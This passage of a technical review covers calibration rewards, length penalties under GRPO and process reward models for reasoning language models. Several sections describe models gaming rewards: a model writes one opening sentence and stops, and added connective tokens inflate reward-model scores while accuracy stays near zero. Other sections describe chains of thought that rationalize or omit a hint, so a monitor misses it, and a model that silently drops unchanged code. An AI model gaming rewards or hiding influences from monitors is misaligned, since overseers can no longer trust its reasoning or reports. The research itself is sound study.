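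EpiCaR had a lower ECE than STaR in the four larger models and a higher one in the two smallest. Its AUROC was higher in all six. Better ranking of answers by confidence can also save computation. Yeom and colleagues report that a confidence-weighted vote over ten solutions from a model trained with EpiCaR matched a simple majority vote over 30 from a model trained with STaR.

The model's ranking of answers by confidence carried over to new tasks better than the confidence values did. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen-3-8B had a higher AUROC after EpiCaR than after STaR (0.72 compared with 0.68), but its ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The model must have been mainly underconfident, because it got 89.5% of the problems right, and even complete certainty on every answer would have produced an ECE of only about 0.11. Its confidence was probably still calibrated to the harder MATH problems,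 where only about half of its solutions were correct. A developer who wants reliable confidence values on a new task would have to recalibrate the model on that task.

### What the final number leaves open

None of these rewards depends on how the model arrived at its confidence, and a model can give a calibrated number without examining its reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before reasoning from confidence after it. Beforehand, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question, but afterward it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. If six of ten attempts at a question succeed, the best estimate before reasoning is 0.6 for every attempt, and the ideal estimate afterward is 1 for the six that succeed and 0 for the other four. *CALIBER* trains the earlier estimate on the results of the whole group of attempts and the later one on the result of the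 single attempt.

If a model answers a question correctly in six of ten attempts and gives a confidence of 0.6 each time, it is perfectly calibrated on that question, but its confidence does not depend on what it wrote in each attempt. Bulut found the same weakness in probes that recognized hard problems but could not tell good attempts from bad ones. Damani and colleagues provide some evidence that RLCR models do better. They had the model solve each question 16 times from scratch and assess one fixed solution 16 times. Confidence varied more across the different solutions than across repeated assessments of the same one, so it depends on the solution as well as the question. This does not establish whether confidence is higher for the correct solutions to a given question, which an AUROC computed within each question would measure.

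A model can also be calibrated while rationalizing. Suppose it picks whatever option a hint names, writes an argument for it that is unrelated to the hint, and states a confidence of 60%. If the hints are right 60% of the time, its confidence is calibrated, even though its accuracy doesn't depend on the argument. If the hints became less reliable, 60% would be too high, and nothing in the chain of thought would explain why.

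For example, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 examples of careful doubts about a solution before applying RLCR in mathematics. On new tasks, it had the lowest calibration error of all their mathematics-trained models, 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%. They found that it often identified the correct answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, apparently a habit from training on mathematics. Telling it in the prompt not to write numbers when the question had nothing to do with mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%. Its confidence scores did not indicate that it had already found many of the right answers.

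## Length penalties

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. Developers use one mainly to save money, since every token takes computation. It could also teach a model to stop when further reasoning wouldn't help, but if the penalty is too large, the model may drop steps it needs.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) gives an early description of the method. When asked "How much is 1+1?", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote more than a page. After training with a length penalty, it reached the same answer within a few tokens.

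### The main forms

In the formulas below, L is the number of tokens in a response. The simplest reward subtracts a fixed amount per token from correct answers:

correct answer: 1 − γL

wrong answer: 0

A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly. But a long correct answer can also fall to 0 if γ is too large. With γ = 0.0001, this happens at 10,000 tokens. Arora and Zanette avoid it by comparing L with the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses to the same question:

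correct answer: 1 − α · σ((L − mean) / std)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As long as α is below 1, even an extremely long correct answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one.

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, instead used a bonus that depends on the shortest and longest responses in the group. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it as

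λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

correct answer: 1 + βλ

wrong answer: β · min(0, λ)

A wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

A hard cutoff is a cruder penalty that gives a reward of 1 to correct answers within the length limit and 0 to everything else, so it puts no direct pressure on responses already under the limit to get shorter.

Other penalties depend on how hard the question is for the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, describe one called ALP. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the share of the G rollouts that are correct, then

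reward = c − β · L · max(p, 1/G)

The penalty per token is highest on questions the model always solves and lowest on those it solves at most once.

Suppose three of four rollouts are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong, with a length of 2,000 tokens. The table uses γ = 0.00004, β = 0.2 for the group bonus, β = 0.00004 for ALP and a cutoff of 4,000 tokens.

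| Form | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 3,000 | Correct, 5,000 | Wrong, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Group bonus | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard cutoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ALP | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

### How normalization magnifies a small penalty

With these rewards, even a tiny length penalty can determine the whole GRPO update, although correctness appears to matter far more than length. This can happen because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

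| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 (all correct) | 0.85 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 (all correct) | 0.985 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 (half correct) | 0.425 | 0.426 | +1.11, +0.88, −1.00, −1.00 |

When every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a small difference. Making the reward gap ten times smaller would not change the advantages. In the mixed group, which also contains wrong answers, both correct responses get a positive advantage, and the gap between their advantages is 0.23 instead of 2. A correct response with a reward of 0.8 therefore gets an advantage of +0.88 in the mixed group but −1 in the all-correct group, the same as a wrong answer.

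A group of answers that are all correct has no effect on the model without a length penalty, but with one it has as much effect as a group that is half wrong. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, so the pressure to be brief grows during training even if the developer never changes the penalty.

Arora and Zanette show this more generally. If all rollouts are correct and their rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response then has an advantage of

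(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

and α has dropped out. They therefore left out the division. When they put it back as a test, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it.

Without the division, a larger α shortened responses more but also reduced accuracy more. At α = 0.1, the 7B model's responses to MATH problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about 1%. At α = 0.2, the model learned to shorten its responses most on easy problems. Compared with the same training without a penalty, it used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 22% fewer on the AIME.

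### Why accuracy falls under a hard cutoff

In earlier work, models trained with a length cutoff often lost accuracy, which led researchers to design more elaborate penalties. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 40,000 competition problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They argue that the drop in accuracy came from the training algorithm rather than the penalty.

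| Problem | Observation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy advantages | Their variance was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 | Divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of the group |
| Loss of exploration | The cap on updates blocked changes to about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" | Raise the upper cap |
| Too few informative questions | Early on, all 16 rollouts earned 0 on nearly half the questions; later, all 16 earned 1 on almost 40% | Discard these questions and draw others |

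The cap matters because GRPO stops training on a token once an update has changed its probability too much. Rare words that start a new line of reasoning reach that point easily. With the ordinary cap, the model's choices became too predictable for it to find other short solutions.

Liu and colleagues also think that the questions with 16 successes taught the model to write too little. But equal rewards give advantages of zero, so these questions more likely took up places in the batch that others could have used. Discarding them helped. The model first cut its responses sharply, then lengthened them again until it was using most of the limit.

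The full recipe gave these results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 51.7% | 56.7% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 68.0% | 69.7% | 7,747 | 2,405 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano 8B | 73.4% | 73.4% | 5,996 | 2,735 |

The paper claims a cut in length of over 70%, but the reduction was 77% for the smallest model and 69% for the 7B model. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the extra training in mathematics, not from brevity. The Nemotron model, which was stronger to begin with, kept its average score but fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on the 2024 AIME. Liu and colleagues recovered this loss by scaling down the largest quarter of the weight changes and adding only those to the original model. The merged model still wrote 46% less than the original.

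None of the more complicated penalties tried with the same recipe gave both shorter responses and higher accuracy than the cutoff. Each improved one and worsened the other.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a much simpler method in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They also used a cutoff, but dropped both the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. This leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own responses that are correct and short enough. The 1.5B model's response length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. For the 7B model, length fell by 70% and accuracy slipped from 73.3% to 72.8%. Neither method divides by the group's standard deviation, which may account for much of their success.

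### Hard questions and easy ones

A fixed penalty per token takes no account of how much reasoning a question needs. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two ways in which this can go wrong. One is that wrong answers distort the comparison between lengths. Suppose n of G rollouts are correct, with an average length of L̄. Under the linear penalty, and before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct response is

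A_i = (1 − n/G) − γ(L_i − (n/G) · L̄)

The formula compares L_i with only a fraction of L̄, because wrong answers score 0 and bring down the group's mean. It would make more sense to compare L_i with L̄ itself. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and average 8,000 tokens, the baseline is 2,000. A correct response of 6,000 tokens is then treated as 4,000 tokens too long, even though it is shorter than the average correct response. With γ = 0.00004, its advantage is 0.59, whereas a comparison with L̄ would give 0.83.

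Peng and colleagues call this a diluted baseline and say that it stops the model from distinguishing necessary from redundant reasoning. The algebra supports only a narrower claim, that dilution weakens the incentive to be correct on hard questions. Dilution subtracts the same 0.24 from every correct response in the group, which reduces their lead over the wrong responses but doesn't change which correct responses training favors. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo much of that reduction, because smaller rewards also have a smaller spread.

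The other problem is a mismatch between penalty and difficulty. A γ that is mild enough for hard questions, which need long chains, may be too weak to remove padding from easy ones. Their remedy calculates a separate advantage for length among the correct responses only, then multiplies it by the share of rollouts that were correct. If one rollout in eight succeeds, length counts for an eighth of what it would on a question the model always solves. They compared this with a linear penalty and with no penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B:

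| Benchmark | No penalty | Linear penalty | Scaled by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens |
| MATH500 | 86.1%, 4,166 tokens | 84.3%, 3,069 tokens | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens |
| AMC23 | 76.1%, 6,953 tokens | 74.5%, 5,336 tokens | 76.3%, 5,556 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

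The scaled penalty clearly did better, but the losses don't fit the explanation that the linear penalty suppressed necessary reasoning on hard questions. In that case, accuracy should have fallen most on the AIME, but it fell by 9 points on the easiest benchmark and by less than 2 on each of the others. Normalization explains this better, because the run with the linear penalty used standard GRPO, and groups in which every answer is correct are most common among easy questions.

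A fixed target length can cause the damage that Peng and colleagues describe. The L1 method adds an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt and penalizes any deviation from that number. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a 7B model trained this way lost less than 1 point on GSM8K but fell from 54.0% to 39.3% on the 2024 AIME, where its output shrank from 13,960 tokens to 3,390.

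The token limit can also depend on a question's difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained their models further with a limit of 2,000 tokens on questions that the model solved at least half the time and 4,000 on the rest. This shortened responses by about another 15% for the 1.5B model and 10% for the 7B model. Average accuracy barely changed, though the 7B model lost 1.7 points on the AIME.

All of these methods estimate a question's difficulty from the model's own success rate. This helps when training has made the model worse at a question, because the penalty relaxes. But it can mislead when the model answers correctly by a lucky shortcut, because the question then looks easy and receives the full penalty.

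### Training on truncated chains

Reasoning models rarely write short responses, so reinforcement learning has few to strengthen. Almost none of the 500 responses DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B gave to one math problem had fewer than 1,000 tokens. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this shortage with a method called Just-Enough Thinking (JET).

1. The model writes complete responses as usual.
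2. The researchers cut these at several points and add a sentence in which the model says it has enough information, so that it answers at once.
3. Complete and truncated responses both go into the group. All correct ones earn a bonus for length, which is largest for the shortest.

The short responses are almost entirely the model's own text, so learning from them doesn't require it to imitate an unfamiliar style.

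In a preliminary test on MATH500, the 7B model kept over 90% of its correct answers when it could use only the first three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little to correctness. The results support this for the last quarter of the reasoning, but removing the whole second half lost about a quarter of the correct answers.

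JET's own base algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Comparing the two helps to separate the effect of truncation from that of further training. The figures are even averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 58.9% | 6,091 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 61.1% | 4,801 |
| 1.5B, JET | 63.3% | 3,462 |
| 7B, before | 74.5% | 5,199 |
| 7B, DAPO | 76.0% | 4,396 |
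| 7B, JET | 75.2% | 3,956 |

JET improved both accuracy and token use for the small model. For the larger one, it saved another 10% of tokens compared with DAPO but lost about half of the accuracy gain.

Of the methods here, JET is the most directly relevant to answer loss. If a chain reaches the correct answer halfway through but ends with a wrong one, the copy truncated at the correct answer gets a reward and the complete copy gets none, so training favors stopping there. A plain length penalty can't do this because it only compares responses that the model finished on its own. Han and colleagues measured accuracy and length, but not how often the trained models still lost correct answers.

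### Whether shorter reasoning is more disciplined

A model can satisfy a length penalty without reasoning any better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a penalty on the number of words led models to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words for a program to count.

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with penalties of many different strengths, producing versions that differed mainly in response length. In most cases, accuracy was highest at a medium length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME when trained with a penalty that brought it to about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens when trained without one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalized one or slightly better.

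To find out why, they sampled many answers to each question and looked at the most common one. This answer was correct more often as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. Single responses were less accurate because many of them differed from the most common answer. If six of ten responses agree on the correct answer, a majority vote is correct, but a user who sees only one response has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. Very short responses also varied, but their most common answer was wrong more often.

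This resembles Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer responses to a question were less coherent but about as accurate. A moderate length penalty makes single answers more dependable, which suits a user who will see only one. Someone who can generate many responses and take a vote might prefer the version that reasons longer, though voting takes less compute when responses are short.

Liu and colleagues counted steps and words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" in responses to the 2024 AIME, before and after they trained the 7B model:

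| Responses | Steps before | Steps after | Such words before | Such words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 245 | 108 | 85 | 28 |
| Wrong | 736 | 131 | 361 | 81 |

They see this as a reduction in overthinking. But the rate of such words rose from 49 to 62 per hundred steps in wrong responses, while it fell from 35 to 26 in correct ones. When the model was failing, it changed direction at least as often per step as before, but it wrote fewer steps. Its accuracy on these problems stayed at about 55%, so most of the 600 steps it no longer wrote had been useless.

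To look for side effects outside mathematics, a 2026 experiment trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's form of length penalty on their training problems. The original and penalized models were then asked how many spelling mistakes were in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained one, "independant". The original model found it in 94 of 100 attempts by checking the text word by word, while the penalized model found it in 84 of 100. In half of its failures, the penalized model had judged whole paragraphs at a time and reported no mistakes. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but the test used only one text. When prompted to work step by step, the penalized model went back to checking every word.

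The model took a different shortcut on a programming task that required it to move one function out of a class and return the complete code. After training with a stronger penalty, it made the change correctly but often left out the rest of the class. When the experimenters reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part and its success rate recovered, so it was omitting only unchanged code. A user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose the omitted functions. The chain of thought contained no sign that the model had decided to leave them out.

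The penalty also changed how models refused. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, three penalized models refused curtly more often and explained their refusals less often, while the overall refusal rate hardly changed. In ordinary conversations, a judge found no clear difference in tone, confusion or made-up facts between models trained with and without the penalty.

A penalty on total length discourages both redundant work and necessary work, such as reading every word when checking spelling. Penalizing only the redundant segments could in principle avoid this.

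### What a monitor can still see

A shorter chain of thought also gives a monitor less to read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties as one reason chains of thought may become harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used each model with a cutoff, the group bonus from Kimi, and L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 combinations of model and setting.

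Their first measure was whether a chain of thought helps another model predict how the original model will answer a similar question. If a_no is the share of correct predictions without the chain and a_cot the share with it, the normalized gain is

(a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For example, going from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Training for brevity reduced this gain significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The main cause was that the trained models answered the same question less consistently, which no explanation can make up for, rather than missing information. Changes in the gain correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

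A length penalty in mathematics training made Olmo3-7B worse at applying its own stated reasons in medicine. When the original model judged from patients' records whether they had diabetes, it relied almost entirely on blood glucose. It answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic level and "no" for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" for 91% of patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its chains still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched the glucose level. Not every method had this effect. The group bonus, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's chains by 65%, and the gain rose slightly.

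The other measure was whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor flags influenced answers and doesn't flag the others. When the influence was a user's political views or other preferences, training lowered no model's score by more than 0.08, even when it shortened chains by up to 70%. Mentioning a user's views takes only a sentence, so a short chain still has room for it.

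In medical questions, the prompt stated that most colleagues favored a certain wrong option, or that doctors most often chose it. Most trained models again lost 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some short chains left the cue out. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, its chains appeared to ignore the cue in 40% of cases, up from 6%. When Qwen3-4B gave the suggested answer, its chains mentioned the colleagues only as agreeing with a clinical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%. That looks like rationalization, and a monitor would have little reason to flag it.

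The loss depended more on how far a chain had shrunk from the model's usual length than on its length in tokens. Olmo's chains under the 512-token target were longer than Qwen3-8B's after training with a cutoff, yet the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo's chains and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B's. The three L1 targets are instructions to the same trained model, and Qwen3-4B lost little with a target of 3,000 tokens, so much of the damage at 512 came from requesting a very short chain and was reversible.

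The 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B even found the opposite for the hints discussed earlier. Penalized models that switched to a hinted answer were more likely to say that they had relied on the hint. The increase was larger than shorter responses alone would explain, and the experiment found no convincing cause. The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint, because an earlier keyword search for any mention of it had suggested a decline.

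OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 24 test environments and finds that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that chains that left out a hint the model had used were longer than those that mentioned it. OpenAI mostly varied how much a model reasoned, while Anthropic compared chains that mentioned the hint with chains that didn't. More reasoning can give a model more chances to mention an influence, even if the chains that never mention it are long.

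OpenAI also found that a small model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. The small model uses more computation and is sometimes slightly less capable, a tradeoff the company calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain. A developer can use less computation by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and giving the monitor the reasoning that the model writes in response. This helped most at low effort, where the original chains are shortest, and the developer needs to do it only when a response calls for closer inspection.

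## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A length penalty reduces the reward as much for a necessary step as for an unnecessary one. Treating the two differently requires a score for each step, which a process reward model provides. This is usually a language model with a small added output layer. It takes the question and the reasoning up to the end of a step, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A high number means the reasoning looks sound so far.

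### Right answers from invalid steps

Step scores are attractive because a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning, yet an outcome reward gives full credit for the answer even when the reasoning is wrong. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. The problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4, so the answer is 32. The model described a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, gave its area as 256, and divided by 8 for no valid reason to get 32.

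Chen and colleagues studied hard problems, which small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these were still below 10% after training, even though the model had solved each of them at least once along the way. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model they examined most closely, GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct solutions to these unlearned problems lower than in correct solutions to others, and the gap widened during training. Ensuring that every group of attempts contained a success did not help. The researchers blame flawed internal representations. It may also matter that a lucky success contains little reasoning worth reinforcing.

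### Where step labels come from

Developers train a process reward model on examples of good and bad steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people marked the steps of mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect, stopping at the first error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is still in use. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model they trained on it to choose the best of many sampled solutions.

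Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) replaced the annotators with repeated completions. A model completes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on whether those completions reach the correct answer. If six of eight do, the step might get 0.75. The label measures how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from that step, not whether the step is valid. An error will therefore get a high label if the model usually notices and repairs it, while a valid step will get a low label if the model struggles with what comes next.

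A third source is another language model that judges each step. This is cheap, but the process reward model then learns the judge's mistakes. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe all three sources in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* and note that some developers filter automatic labels for consensus.

Depending on its source, a step's score of 0.8 can be either the probability that the reasoning contains no error so far or the probability that it will end in the right answer.

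### Turning many scores into one reward

GRPO normally needs one reward per rollout, so a developer has to combine the step scores. The rule makes a large difference:

| Chain | Sum | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Four steps at 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Four steps at 0.95, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.95 | 3.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
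| One step at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sum is highest for the ten-step chain, although each of its steps scored lower, so training on the sum would encourage padding. The minimum is highest for the four good steps and falls sharply when one step is bad. The product also falls when a step is bad, but it shrinks so much with length that ten decent steps score little better than four with an obvious mistake. The last step's score doesn't reflect the mistake unless the process reward model keeps later scores low while the error remains.

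The last row is a warning. Under every rule except the sum, the best response in the table is a single harmless sentence.

### Step rewards in a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared outcome, process and mixed rewards on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on GSM8K's grade-school problems. These come with worked solutions, so the researchers did not need a process reward model. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, minus a penalty if the chain had more than 1.5 times as many steps. The mixed rewards were

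reward = λ · process + (1 − λ) · outcome

They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and checked on 45 of them whether the chain was logically valid.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid chains |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

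The process reward gave the most correct answers but the fewest valid chains. According to the abstract, it produced more valid steps, but the paper's table contradicts this. GPT-4o, as judge, often found contradictions in the process-reward chains, and their length differed from the worked solution by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome reward. The process reward checked each calculation separately, so two matching steps earned credit even if the text between them made no sense. Mixing in a small share of outcome reward seems to have prevented this.

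These results are a poor guide to large reasoning models. Each condition had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The λ = 0.1 run did worse than the run with no process reward. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but it could equally be chance variation of several points between runs. The gap in validity between the process and outcome rewards, 10 valid chains against 18, could also be chance, although the gap between 10 and 27 is harder to dismiss. The last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer, so even the "process only" reward partly checked the outcome.

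Harder tasks also rarely come with a worked solution to compare against. The experiment does show that a model's arguments can be worse when it is rewarded for correct steps, perhaps because of the reward.

### What process reward models reward by mistake

Palandye and colleagues' reward was hard to fool because it compared numbers, but a learned process reward model is much easier to fool. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of these models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success, so the researchers used the score for the last step. The Qwen models are meant to find the first error, so they used the lowest score across the steps.

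First they edited existing solutions and recorded how much the score changed. These are the averages for the 7B versions:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changed the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserted an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapped in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removed the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

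Both models correctly ignored harmless rewording. But Qwen's score hardly changed when the question was removed, even though a solution can't be correct without a question to answer. (Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably detects a swapped question, with a typical drop of 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.20.) Qwen did penalize wrong numbers and unfounded assumptions heavily, so the paper's conclusion that these models detect fluency more than logic is too strong for Qwen.

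The researchers then searched for text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. For the 1.5B Skywork model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight solutions to AIME problems. The same tokens also raised the score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from another year. The tokens were mostly connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. The 7B Skywork model's score rose by at most 0.07 on the second set, and Qwen's score did not rise reliably.

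In the last test, the researchers made no attempt to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with GRPO, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen one, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the trained model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop. The minimum rule had helped against added tokens, but it gave this response a high score because the sentence contains no error.

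To find out what Skywork had rewarded, they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, so at least 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't have been much real progress either, because accuracy stayed near zero.

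The near-zero accuracy is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because a 1.5B model of this kind can hardly solve AIME problems under any reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same model with an ordinary outcome reward, and it also scored 0% on the AIME. Their experiments measure the harm better because they include problems the model can solve. When the product of step scores replaced the outcome reward, accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO, and the average over six benchmarks was 10.0%, compared with 24.8%. With a 7B model, the average was only about a point lower, 40.9% compared with 42.0%. The harm therefore depends heavily on the model being trained, though one comparison at each size doesn't show why.

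A second process reward model can expose this kind of exploitation. Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model using Qwen's scores as the reward. On a test where the small model was right less than 2% of the time, Qwen gave its solutions an average score of 0.51, while a second reward model, Math-Shepherd, gave them 0.03.

### Step scores as a fallback

Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate to get the benefit of step scores with less of this risk. It targets a weakness of GRPO, which gets no training signal from a question when every rollout fails. If the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. For the 1.5B model, 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH training set received no reward before training, and 39.9% still received none after a full pass through the data. On a harder set, the share fell from 82.9%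 to 78.2%.

VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers. Only when all the answers are wrong does it do the following:

1. The process reward model scores every step of every rollout.
2. Each step gets a value, which is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that rollout.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean value and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that step.

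Suppose one failed rollout has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 and 0.3. Each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of later steps, which gives 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 for the first rollout and 0.9 and 0.3 for the second. These five values have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.71, +0.23 and −1.08 for the first rollout's steps and +0.07 and −0.92 for the second's. Training then reinforces the promising early steps of each failed rollout and discourages the last step.

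The paper reports improvements of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model. These are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on the AIME counts as 50%. The absolute accuracy gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and a single benchmark accounts for over two thirds of the smaller model's total gain.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
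| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without step scores | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| The same, but only when all rollouts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the restriction to failed groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups matters most. With that restriction, even the crude product reward worked. The rest of the method adds about a point. VeriGate as a whole also scores about a point higher than Dr. GRPO, which changes how GRPO normalizes its updates and needs no process reward model.

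Adding up later scores also brings back a problem with sums, because earlier steps get higher values just for having more steps after them. In a chain of ten equally good steps that each score 0.9, the first step has a value of 9.0 and the last a value of 0.9. Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is immune to tricks that shift or rescale all the values in a group uniformly. But a stylistic trick that adds 0.1 to every step's score adds 1.0 to the value of the first of ten steps and only 0.1 to the last, so the proof doesn't cover it. Nor does the proof cover a trick that appears in only some of the rollouts. In practice, correct answers still decide every update where the model produces any.

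### Errors that a later step repairs

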